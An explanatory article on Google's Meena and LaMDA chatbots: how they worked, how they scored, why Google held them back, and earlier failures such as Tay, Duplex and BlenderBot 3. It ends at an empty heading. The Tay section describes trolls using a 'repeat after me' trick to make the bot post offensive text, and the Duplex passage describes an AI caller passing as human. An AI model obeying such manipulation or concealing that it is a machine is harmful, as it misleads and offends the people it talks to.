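# Google's unreleased Meena and LaMDA chatbots and the caution that held them back

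## What were Meena and LaMDA, and what did the public see of them?

Meena and LaMDA were chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary written language. Google built both before OpenAI, a smaller rival, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google published a research paper on Meena in January 2020. The team then gave the system more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Google showed LaMDA at its annual developer conference in May 2021. People outside the company could read about the two systems, and from August 2022 some could try LaMDA in a few set exercises. The general public couldn't converse openly with a Google chatbot until March 2023, when the company began admitting people in the United States and the United Kingdom to Bard, which ran on a small version of LaMDA.

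The order of events has drawn attention because Google did some of the basic research behind ChatGPT. Its researchers invented the Transformer and made it freely available in 2017, according to *LaMDA*, the Google blog post that introduced the system. LaMDA and ChatGPT both use this type of neural network.

### How a chatbot of this kind works

Meena and LaMDA are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text and can then write or converse. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) describes a language model as a "prediction engine" that is given some text and selects one word at a time from the words likely to come next. It does not always choose the most likely word, because that makes for dull writing. In a chatbot, the given text is the conversation so far, and the model's continuation is the reply. Because nobody writes the replies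 beforehand, such a chatbot can respond on almost any subject, but its developers cannot check in advance everything it might produce.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) reported in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that Meena had 2.6 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) reported in *LaMDA* that the largest LaMDA model had 137 billion, about fifty times as many.

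A model that predicts text well may still make a poor conversational partner, so developers usually add fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Google, for instance, paid crowdworkers to label LaMDA's replies for qualities such as sense and safety, and fine-tuned the model on those labels. OpenAI prepared ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned a model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate "reward model" to score replies, then adjusted the chatbot over several rounds so that its replies scored higher.

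Language models also hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. They do this because training favours text that resembles what people write, whether or not it is true. Hsiao and Collins gave the example of Bard getting the scientific name of a common houseplant wrong in an otherwise convincing list. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged the tendency in LaMDA's generation of models, and OpenAI acknowledged it in ChatGPT on the day of release. OpenAI said that the problem was hard to fix, and that training a model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Hallucination alone therefore does not explain why OpenAI released its chatbot and Google did not.

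### The people and the parts of Google

The Meena researchers worked at Google Brain, Google's artificial intelligence research unit. Search is the core business of Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, and search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The obvious product for a better chatbot was Google Assistant, the voice-operated helper on phones and home speakers, which had more than 500 million monthly users around 2020.

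DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought, was a separate laboratory with its own chatbot, Sparrow. DeepMind also decided against releasing Sparrow, citing security, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, published at ChatGPT's launch. Sparrow and the decision not to release it are not part of LaMDA's history.

Daniel De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer at YouTube, started the chatbot as a side project around 2018. Noam Shazeer, a veteran Google Brain engineer who had helped develop the Transformer, joined him later. They pressed for a wider release, but executives refused, and both left in late 2021 to found Character Technologies, whose software lets people create and talk to role-playing chatbots. The LaMDA paper, published after they left, lists both with a note that they did the work while at Google. Shazeer returned to Google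 in 2024 and left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google VP Engineering, Gemini Co-Lead Leaves For OpenAI* (2026).

They worked under Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Dean left the company in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves*, 2026). Pichai still held both posts that month, when he and Hassabis announced changes to Google's AI teams in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

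### What outsiders saw, and when

Google published a paper about Meena, a blog post and a collection of the chatbot's conversations. Crowdworkers had chatted with Meena in tests, but the public could not. In the blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was not releasing a research demonstration to outsiders for the time being because of difficulties with safety and bias. They added that Google was considering whether to give researchers the trained model, perhaps within months.

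LaMDA first appeared at the conference on 18 May 2021, where the audience heard it answer questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and then as a paper airplane, as SiliconANGLE's *Google shows off advances in conversational AI, search and TPU chips* (2021) reported that day. Both conversations were recordings that Google researchers had prepared only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration to Pichai, according to people whom Fox Business described as briefed on the matter. Because Google chose the recordings, outsiders could learn from them that LaMDA could sound good, but not how often it went wrong. The January 2022 paper gave a better idea of that, with test results that put LaMDA below human level on safety and on support for its factual claims.

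In May 2022 Google announced a second version, LaMDA 2, and an app called AI Test Kitchen. Pichai (2022) said at that year's conference that thousands of Google employees had already tried LaMDA, that their testing had reduced inaccurate and offensive replies, and that access would widen over the coming months. Ghahramani (2022) wrote in *Understanding the world through language* that the app would open "to small groups of people gradually". The app began opening on 25 August 2022, and members of the public had to request a place (SiliconANGLE, *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app*, 2022). The first groups were Android phone users in the United States. Google extended registration to New Zealand that October (Google, 2022).

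Even users who got access could not talk to LaMDA freely. Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* described three guided exercises. In one, the user named a place and LaMDA offered ways to imagine it. In another, LaMDA broke a goal into smaller tasks. The third was a conversation about dogs. Pichai had said in May that if a user brought up cricket, the model would steer the conversation back to dogs. Google presented this as a test of whether a model could stay on topic. The restriction also kept the conversation away from most subjects on which the chatbot might embarrass Google.

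Google also invited the novelist Robin Sloan and several other authors to try a writing assistant that ran on LaMDA. Sloan told O'Brien (2023), in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, that such tools were impressive at first and then disappointing "in a thousand little ways". In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, published conversations with it without the company's permission. Many people probably first heard of LaMDA through that dispute.

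ChatGPT was plainer, a text box where anyone with an internet connection could type anything for free. OpenAI called it a research preview and published a list of its faults with it. About four weeks before its release, Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president of research, had told O'Brien that it would not be responsible for Google to let people generate material in bulk without controls "at this stage". Google announced Bard ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

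| Date | Event | Who could use the system |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2020 | Google announces Meena and its research paper | Google's researchers, and crowdworkers in tests |
| 18 May 2021 | Google shows LaMDA at its developer conference | No member of the public; the audience heard two recorded conversations |
| January 2022 | Google publishes the LaMDA paper | No member of the public |
| 11 May 2022 | Google announces LaMDA 2 and AI Test Kitchen | Thousands of Google employees |
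| 25 August 2022 | AI Test Kitchen opens | Small groups of Android users in the US, on request, in guided exercises |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Anyone with an internet connection, free |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | "Trusted testers" chosen by Google |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public | People in the US and UK who joined a waitlist |

### Kinds of release

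"Unreleased" is an imprecise word for a system with this history. A developer can offer outsiders several levels of access to a language model, each with more freedom for them and less control for the developer than the last.

A research paper gives the public the least access. Readers learn how the system works and how it scored, but they have to rely on the developer's own tests. A staged demonstration goes a step further by showing people how the system responds to questions the developer has picked. A limited release gives more access still, but only to invited people or only for narrow uses. AI Test Kitchen was limited in both ways. OpenAI had taken a similar step with GPT-2, an earlier language model. It gave a version to researchers but at first kept the program from the public because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text.

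A programming interface widens access further by letting outside companies send text to the model from their own software and build products on the replies, usually for a fee. The developer can no longer foresee what people will ask, though it knows who its customers are and can cut them off. Google did not promise an interface of this kind for LaMDA until February 2023, in *An important next step on our AI journey*, the post that announced Bard. Public release gives the widest access, since anyone may sign up and ask anything, and every bad answer appears under the developer's name.

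Developers do not always move through these levels of release in order. Google demonstrated LaMDA eight months before it published the paper. The boundaries between levels are also blurred, since members of the public could ask to join AI Test Kitchen, and Bard also began with a waitlist, as Liedtke (2023) reported in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*. Bard still belongs at the top level because its users chose their own subjects and Google meant it for the general public. Google had moved LaMDA up to limited release by the time ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI went straight to the top level with a new chatbot.

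### The delay and the two explanations for it

Google announced Meena almost 38 months before it opened Bard, and first showed LaMDA 22 months before. Those gaps include more than caution. They are periods of deployment lag, which is the whole time between a technical advance and its wide use. Deployment lag includes further research, testing, making a system cheap enough to run for millions of people, and any time that the developer simply waits. A release hold is only that last part, when a developer keeps back a system that it could already offer at an acceptable standard.

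OpenAI also had a lag. ChatGPT's underlying model came from a series that finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI released the chatbot at the end of November. At least some of the months between went into training with human feedback, which doesn't count as a hold. Google likewise kept working on LaMDA throughout, and it launched Bard on a much smaller version of the model that needed less computing power and could serve more people. Measuring Google's hold would require knowing when its chatbot first became good enough to release, and the public timeline doesn't include that date.

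Google may have waited because the systems were not good enough, or because it was unwilling to take the risk. A company spokesman gave the first reason in a report that Fox Business carried, saying that an interesting prototype is still far from a product that people can safely rely on every day. In the same report, current and former employees, most of them unnamed, supported the second explanation. They said that earlier controversies had left executives wary of what a public demonstration could do to Google's reputation and search advertising.

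These explanations overlap more than they seem to, because "good enough" depends on who is offering the system and for what. People who had used tools built on LaMDA said the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. A startup can release a free preview with that fault and a warning, but people use Google to find real restaurants. Google itself said it had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups about what it released.

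## How did the two systems work, and how well did they test?

Meena and LaMDA each composed several possible replies to a message and sent one of them. Meena discarded a few kinds of bad reply, then sent the remaining candidate that its model rated most probable. LaMDA used what it had learned from thousands of human ratings to score its candidates for safety and quality, then looked up factual claims with a search tool. Google tested whether Meena's replies made sense and fitted the conversation, and added measures of safety and factual support when it tested LaMDA.

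### How Meena composed a reply

Meena had an encoder, which processed the conversation so far, and a decoder, which wrote the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The encoder had one block, or stage of calculation, and the decoder had 13 in sequence. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that a more powerful decoder was the key to better conversation. The blocks followed the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer found by an automated search through possible designs.

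Google trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation, in which replies branch off from an opening message. The team first removed messages with web links, messages from accounts with "bot" in their names and messages that a commercial classifier marked as potentially offensive, along with all the replies beneath them. It then followed each branch and treated every message as the reply to those before it, up to a limit of seven, which gave 867 million examples. The limit was a compromise, because longer contexts take more memory, and it meant that Meena had no access to anything a user had said more than seven turns earlier.

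Training had a single aim, which was to lower the model's perplexity. At each step a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that people actually wrote:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens in the test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options each time. Meena's perplexity was 10.2.

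A model with low perplexity can still write dull replies, because the most probable reply is often bland. When Adiwardana and colleagues had Meena search for the most probable answers to "Why do you like the ocean?", most of the top ten were variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." So they had Meena draw 20 replies at random, with more probable words coming up more often, and send the most probable of the 20. This raised Meena's test score by about ten percentage points over sending a single random reply. Drawing 400 replies helped little more than drawing 20 and produced replies that made less sense.

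About a third of the first version's test conversations also contained repetition towards the end. In one, Meena kept saying it would love to go to Japan while the user accused it of lying. The team added a rule that deleted any candidate reply sharing a long run of words with an earlier turn, and a classifier that removed potentially toxic candidates.

### How Google scored Meena

Google devised its own score, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). For each reply, crowdworkers answered whether it made sense in the conversation. If it did, they also answered whether it was specific to that conversation. Suppose someone writes "I love tennis". The reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, so it counts as sensible and not specific. A reply that mentions Roger Federer counts as both. A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific.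 SSA is the plain average of the two percentages:

SSA = (% sensible + % specific) ÷ 2

The team included the second question because a chatbot can score well on the first by being vague. To show this, they built a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot model. None of the trivial program's replies was specific, so its SSA was (70 + 0) ÷ 2 = 35%. DialoGPT's replies were specific 39% of the time, which raised its SSA to 51% and correctly ranked it above the trivial program.

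Google ran two kinds of test. In one, Meena and two rival chatbots, DialoGPT and Cleverbot, continued the same 1,477 conversations of one to three turns, and five crowdworkers rated each reply. In the other, people chatted with the system about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. Google collected 100 of these conversations for each version of Meena, which gave at least 700 rated replies per version.

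In free conversation the basic Meena model scored 72%. Limiting each word choice to the 40 most likely tokens raised that to 74%, and the rule against repetition raised it to 79%. People talking to each other scored 86%. They made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time, since people also run out of ideas or interest. Among rival chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot scored 56% each, DialoGPT 48% and XiaoIce 31%. The XiaoIce figure is probably too low, because Google's volunteers shared an account and may have had a limited version of the product. Meena's lead over the other chatbots is still far larger than the one or two points by which its score varied in repeated tests.

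The researchers were most interested in the link between SSA and perplexity. They compared eight versions of Meena and found that those with lower perplexity had higher SSA. The R² was 0.93, which means a straight line relating the two measures accounts for 93% of the variation in SSA among the versions. A computer can calculate perplexity during training, whereas measuring SSA requires paying people to read conversations. If the link held, Google could improve its chatbot just by making it predict text better, and the team wrote that a human-level score was "potentially within reach". But eight versions of one system are a small sample, and the researchers said it was unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities.

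SSA did not cover safety, and it covered factual accuracy only when a rater happened to notice a mistake. Google's published conversations contain plenty of mistakes. In one, Meena recommended the films *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*, then named Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck as the main characters. In another, it said it lived in southern Arizona, where there was plenty of surfing. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that their short conversations might not reach deeper topics, and that their fixed test contained no basic arithmetic or deeper factual questions.

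### What outsiders made of the Meena results

The Register (2020) reported the results under the heading "Google wins at Google-invented score system" and advised readers to take them with "a massive pinch of salt". Lauren Kunze, chief executive of Pandorabots, which makes Mitsuku, later called for transparent rules to stop companies "announcing an unvetted breakthrough", according to VentureBeat's *Pandorabots bot battle highlights lack of industrywide metrics for open domain AI*. Kunze's company was a competitor, but her complaint was reasonable because nobody outside Google could put their own questions to Meena.

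Researchers at Facebook found a partial way round this. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), Roller, Dinan and colleagues showed people a conversation that Google had published next to one with their own chatbot, BlenderBot. People chose BlenderBot 75% of the time when asked which speaker they would rather talk to at length, and 65% of the time when asked which sounded more human. Another team repeated the comparison for *LEGOEval* (2021), a paper on software for testing chatbots, and got similar results, 72% and 68%.

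Much of BlenderBot's lead seems to have come from its longer replies. The Facebook team had forced it to write at least 20 tokens each time, and its replies were about twice as long as Meena's. Without that minimum, the two chatbots tied on the first question. When judges had to choose between a conversation with Meena and one between two people, they preferred the human conversation 72% of the time, a wider gap than one might expect from SSA scores of 79% for Meena and 86% for people. Google had also removed some toxic conversations from the published set, so these comparisons may overstate Meena's quality.

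Roller and colleagues also found an exception to the link between perplexity and quality. Their largest model had lower perplexity than a smaller one, yet people found it less engaging. They measured engagement, not SSA, so this doesn't contradict Google's finding, but it gives a reason to doubt that better prediction always gives better conversation.

Google's tests also hardly examined its claim that Meena could converse on any topic. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) sorted 50 of the Meena conversations into 39 possible types, including gossip, complaining, making plans and asking a favour. Two annotators agreed that 44 of the 50 were mainly small talk. The same was true of 49 out of 50 conversations between people, so the cause was the test rather than the chatbot, since strangers told only to chat will make small talk. The raters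 in Google's tests also judged replies one at a time, which, as Doğruöz and Skantze pointed out, does not capture whether a conversation is coherent as a whole.

### What Google added in LaMDA

LaMDA was much bigger than Meena, and Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many. Half of the data was conversation from public forums, and the rest came from web pages, Wikipedia and sites about programming. This broader mix of data let LaMDA do things other than chat. The LaMDA paper's examples include a short Python program and a story told in French, German and English.

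The researchers kept the two SSA questions and added a third, whether a reply was interesting, because they had found that a reply could be sensible and specific but still poor. For example, a chatbot asked how to throw a ball might answer that you pick it up and then throw it. The researchers also added measures of safety and groundedness.

Google wrote safety rules based on its AI Principles. The rules covered risks of harm, unfair treatment of groups, and misinformation or opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. They were broad enough to prohibit medical and investment advice, for example, so an "unsafe" reply was not necessarily dangerous. In one published conversation, LaMDA gave the price of Ford shares and then repeatedly refused to say whether the user should buy any.

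Groundedness is the percentage of replies making factual claims in which a known source supports those claims. Google paired it with informativeness, which counts the supported replies as a percentage of all replies. If a chatbot gives 100 replies, 60 of them make factual claims, and sources support 45 of those, its groundedness is 75% (45 ÷ 60) and its informativeness is 45%. A chatbot could raise its groundedness by seldom stating facts, but its informativeness would then fall. A supported reply can still be false, since a source can be wrong.

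Crowdworkers supplied most of the data for these measures by talking to LaMDA and rating its replies:

- **Quality:** Workers held 6,400 conversations on any topic. Five other workers rated each reply, and it counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three said yes.
- **Safety:** Participants held 8,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, some dealt with sensitive topics, and in some the participants deliberately tried to provoke LaMDA into breaking the rules. Three workers checked each reply against the rules. Of about 48,000 replies, 86% were safe.
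- **Groundedness:** Workers held 4,000 conversations in which they asked for information. When LaMDA made a claim that needed checking, they searched for evidence and rewrote the reply to match what they found. In another 1,000 conversations, workers marked whether LaMDA's own searches and corrections were right.

All this amounted to less than 0.001% of the data Google used in the first stage of training. Google fine-tuned LaMDA on this smaller set so that the same model could write replies and predict how people would rate them.

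### One reply, step by step

When a user sends a message, LaMDA first draws candidate replies at random, much as Meena did. Google gave their number as 16 when describing the model before fine-tuning, but only as "several" when announcing the finished system.

The model then predicts a safety rating for each candidate and drops any that fall below a threshold. Google could raise or lower this threshold to suit a particular product. Next, the model estimates the probability that a rater would call each surviving candidate sensible, specific and interesting, and ranks the candidates by this formula:

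score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

In a made-up example, a plain but sound candidate has probabilities of 0.9 for sensible, 0.6 for specific and 0.2 for interesting, so it scores 3 × 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.5. A livelier candidate that is less likely to make sense has 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, so it scores 3 × 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 3.4 and ranks lower. If all three qualities counted equally, the lively candidate would rank higher, with 2.2 against 1.7. Google chose the triple weight for sensibleness because it worked well on all the measures.

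In the last stage, LaMDA checked facts using a calculator, a translator and a search system. Starting from its draft reply, the model wrote either a query for these tools or a message to the user, and the first word of its output determined where the text went. After each query, it received the result and could query again or rewrite the draft. The loop ended when the model wrote to the user or reached a set maximum number of queries.

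In one such case in the LaMDA paper, a researcher asked LaMDA what it thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. The draft reply praised her work and added that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This plausible-sounding claim doesn't fit the dates. The paper places Miró's career between 1918 and the late 1960s, and Gascoigne did not hold a solo exhibition until the early 1970s. LaMDA searched for the two names together, and the first result was a museum page noting that Gascoigne had come to art late in life. It sent the same query again and got the next result, which mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. The final reply left Miró out, called Gascoigne's life inspiring, mentioned the flower arrangement and linked to the museum page.

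LaMDA dropped the claim about Miró because it had found no support for it, although nothing in the search results contradicted it. It then substituted a fact that it could support. The method therefore depends on the model searching for the right claim and acting on the results.

### How well LaMDA tested

Google tested three sizes of model, each before and after fine-tuning. These are its results for the smallest and the largest, in percent:

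| Measure | 2 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 137 billion, before fine-tuning | 2 billion, fine-tuned | 137 billion, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 76.6 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 92.3 |
| Specificity | 46.5 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| Interestingness | 10.8 | 15.8 | 23.4 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 84.8 | 88.0 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Groundedness | 45.0 | 57.9 | 53.0 | 73.2 |
| Informativeness | 29.2 | 41.3 | 41.8 | 62.3 |

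The quality scores come from the same 1,477 short conversations that Google had used for Meena. The safety score comes from 1,458 turns in which people had tried to provoke bad replies. LaMDA broke the rules in about one in 21 of these replies, and would presumably have done so less often in ordinary use. To measure groundedness, workers rated 784 replies in conversations on a wide range of subjects. More than a quarter of the replies that made factual claims had no known source to support them. LaMDA linked to a source in 65% of the replies that needed one.

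Google concluded that making the model larger improved quality but did little for safety. Google's explanation was that the text used in the first stage of training includes both safe and unsafe examples, and a larger model gets better at imitating both. Fine-tuning is what makes it favor the safe ones. When someone asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the model's answer was "Uranium" before fine-tuning and to see a doctor afterwards.

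The figures support a weaker form of that conclusion. Without fine-tuning, the largest model beat the smallest by only 3.2 points on safety and 3.6 on sensibleness. Size helped much more with groundedness, possibly because a larger model can memorise more facts. Fine-tuning had a clearer effect. It cut the largest model's unsafe replies from 12% to under 5%, and the smallest model with fine-tuning was safer than the largest without it. Google therefore could not count on bigger models to make its chatbot safe. It needed more human ratings, which the researchers described as expensive, slow and complex to collect.

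Google also had crowdworkers write replies to the same test conversations. LaMDA scored close to the workers on several measures and higher on interestingness. The researchers warned that this was a weak standard, since the workers had little training and no particular incentive to be interesting. LaMDA's safety and groundedness scores remained well below those of workers who could use the search tools.

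The researchers also tried LaMDA in two roles closer to how a product might use it. In one it spoke as Mount Everest and taught people about the mountain, and in the other it recommended music. Setting up the Everest character took one opening line, in which LaMDA introduced itself as the mountain. It stayed in character in 91% of its replies, and raters found 65% of them helpful, against 18% for the model without fine-tuning. But about 30% of the Everest character's replies contained facts that raters could not trace to a known source, which is a high rate for a teaching tool. Raters found 57% of the music version's replies helpful. About 7% of its replies contained a broken link, and about 9% did not recommend any music.

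In other published conversations, LaMDA made mistakes soon after answering correctly. One user asked when the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon. LaMDA correctly replied that there was no evidence he had, but a few messages later it said he had brought back moon rocks. Another user asked how many of 184,624 apples would remain after giving away 18,371. LaMDA had just added two longer numbers correctly, but it got this wrong. When the user reworded the question, it answered "6".

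### The limits that the researchers admitted

Much of the LaMDA paper's long section on limitations concerns safety. Fine-tuning made replies safer on average, but the researchers said more work was needed on the "long tail" of inappropriate replies, meaning the many kinds that each occur rarely. Most of the people who tried to provoke LaMDA found the common problems but missed the rare ones. Rare faults matter more in a public chatbot than in a research model, because a fault that never appears in 1,458 test turns could still appear every day among millions of users.

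The safety labels were also coarse. Each reply was marked only safe or unsafe, so mild rudeness counted the same as encouragement to self-harm. Google combined all its rules into one score, so the 95.2% does not show how often LaMDA broke the serious ones. The score also did not measure slow effects, such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot. Everyone who held the safety conversations was in the United States, and the researchers had written the rules with American society in mind. Of those who answered a survey, 56% were aged 25 to 34.

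A model could follow every rule and still be biased. It might hardly ever refer to women in a conversation about chief executives, for example, even if no single reply was offensive. The researchers noticed a possible case in the Everest conversations, where LaMDA named Edmund Hillary as the first to reach the summit and left out Tenzing Norgay, who climbed it with him.

The researchers also warned that people tend to treat convincing chatbots socially, even when they know the chatbots are not human, and may confide in one that seems to confide in them. Others might not realise they were talking to a machine. The researchers saw a risk that someone could use the technology to deceive people or imitate a particular person's writing style. These risks arise from the chatbot being convincing, so better test scores would not remove them and might increase them.

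Google described the LaMDA in the paper as "just a recipe for generating 'LaMDAs'", not the final version, and said it might eventually use the recipe to make versions ready for specific products. The researchers suggested that different uses might need different levels of safety and groundedness, depending on the risks and benefits of each. They did not say what level would be enough for any particular use, or for a chatbot open to everyone.

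## What had earlier chatbot failures taught large companies?

The best-known chatbot failure before Meena was Tay, which Microsoft withdrew within a day of its release in 2016 because it was posting racist messages. Large companies learned from Tay and several later cases that a few offensive outputs could attract more attention than everything else a system did. But there is little sign that these failures did lasting commercial damage, and Tay went wrong partly because of a mechanism that Meena and LaMDA did not have.

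### Tay

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot imitated the style of a 19-year-old American woman, and any Twitter user could talk to it. At the launch, Microsoft said that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person (Fortune, 2016). Tay also used people's responses to refine its general model of conversation, according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*. What one person wrote to Tay could therefore affect what it later wrote to someone else.

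Some users set out to exploit this. The easiest trick was to write "repeat after me", which got Tay to post whatever came next. Microsoft never made clear whether it had built in this ability or Tay had learned it. Tay also wrote offensive messages without being told what to say. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied "It was made up". Microsoft had given Tay safe, prewritten answers on some sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. But prewritten answers only cover the subjects that their writers think of beforehand.

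Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised in a blog post, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. Lee said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one message until Microsoft removed it again.

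### XiaoIce, the chatbot that lasted

Microsoft had some reason to expect better, because it had been running a similar chatbot in China since May 2014. XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, joined 1.5 million chat groups in its first 72 hours. By July 2018 it had 660 million users on more than 40 platforms, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). That figure counts everyone who had subscribed, so probably far fewer people talked to it regularly.

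XiaoIce also learned from its users. By May 2018, Microsoft had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from its conversations, and 70% of its replies came from that store. Microsoft filtered the pairs before XiaoIce could reuse them, removing inappropriate content and personal information and keeping only replies that suited the character it had designed, a sympathetic 18-year-old girl with a sense of humour. This suggests that learning from the public was not enough by itself to ruin a chatbot, although Zhou and colleagues described the system two years after Tay, and Microsoft may have tightened the filters in between.

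XiaoIce had its own troubles, mostly political. In November 2016 reporters found that it dodged questions about subjects like the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Microsoft confirmed to Fortune (2016) that it filtered some of the conversation. The filter didn't catch everything, and in August 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent removed XiaoIce from its chat app after the bot said its "China dream is to go to America", as Darrow (2017) reported in *Uh Oh*. XiaoIce survived, and in 2020 Microsoft turned it into an independent company and kept a stake, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft to spin off popular chatbot Xiaoice into independent entity*.

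### Google's own embarrassments

Google had already faced a scandal of its own in 2015, when Google Photos, an app that labels pictures by what they show, labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. A spokeswoman said that Google was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, and the company promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces. Instead, it stopped using the gorilla label, even for pictures of gorillas, according to a Wired report cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*.

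The label was still missing eight years later. When The New York Times tested the app in 2023, searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Apple's photo app found only pictures containing the word "gorilla", such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both companies seem to have accepted an app that could not find most primates to avoid a small risk of repeating the insult.

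Duplex, a Google voice system that telephoned businesses to make bookings, caused a different kind of trouble. At its demonstration in May 2018, Pichai played recordings of it calling a hair salon and a restaurant. It said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered seemed not to realise that they were talking to a machine. Critics called this deceptive. Google said within days that Duplex would identify itself, and later that year began offering it to some owners of its Pixel phones. People had objected because Duplex imitated a human so well, which was also one of the risks that the LaMDA researchers later described.

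### Meta's two demonstrations in 2022

Meta, which owns Facebook, made two language models available to the public in the months before ChatGPT. The first was BlenderBot 3, a successor to the chatbot that Facebook's researchers had compared with Meena. It had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet and stored notes on what users told it. Meta opened it to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explained in *BlenderBot 3* that a separate program checked each reply before the user saw it, and that the chatbot changed the subject if the reply looked unsafe. Users had to acknowledge that it might say untrue or offensive things and promise not to provoke it into doing so.

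Within days people were sharing the chatbot's worst replies. Fortune (2022) reported a screenshot in which it appeared to say that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". It also claimed that Donald Trump was still president and called Meta's own chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "too creepy and manipulative", according to Information Age.

Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, answered the critics on 8 August in a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She wrote that some of the chatbot's replies were "painful to see" but that researchers needed public demonstrations to build robust systems. She reported that users had flagged 0.11% of its 260,000 messages as inappropriate, and Meta left BlenderBot 3 online.

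Its researchers later published a fuller count in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), based on about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed roughly 30% of users as hostile or toxic. Paid raters judged 0.6% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in ordinary conversations and 2.4% in hostile ones, or 1.1% overall. The overall figure was about ten times the rate at which users had flagged inappropriate replies, partly because most users never gave feedback. At 1.1%, around 30,000 of the chatbot's 2.8 million replies would have been inappropriate, or nearly 300 a day.

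The demonstration also helped Meta improve its chatbot, as Pineau had said it would. Xu and colleagues trained a new version on the conversations, and raters judged 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%.

In mid-November 2022, Meta opened a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science. Meta had trained it on selected scientific work, including 48 million papers, and advertised that it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. *Galactica* (2022), the paper that introduced it, reported that it scored 20.4% on a set of mathematics problems, against 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size. But users found that it also produced confident scientific text that was false and sometimes offensive. Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November, after three days.

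Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun "casually misusing" Galactica. Pineau was more conciliatory a year later. She told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project that people had taken for a product, and that it hallucinated less than other models. She said Meta had withdrawn it so that nobody would be misled, and had "probably misjudged" what people would expect of it.

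### The lesson companies took

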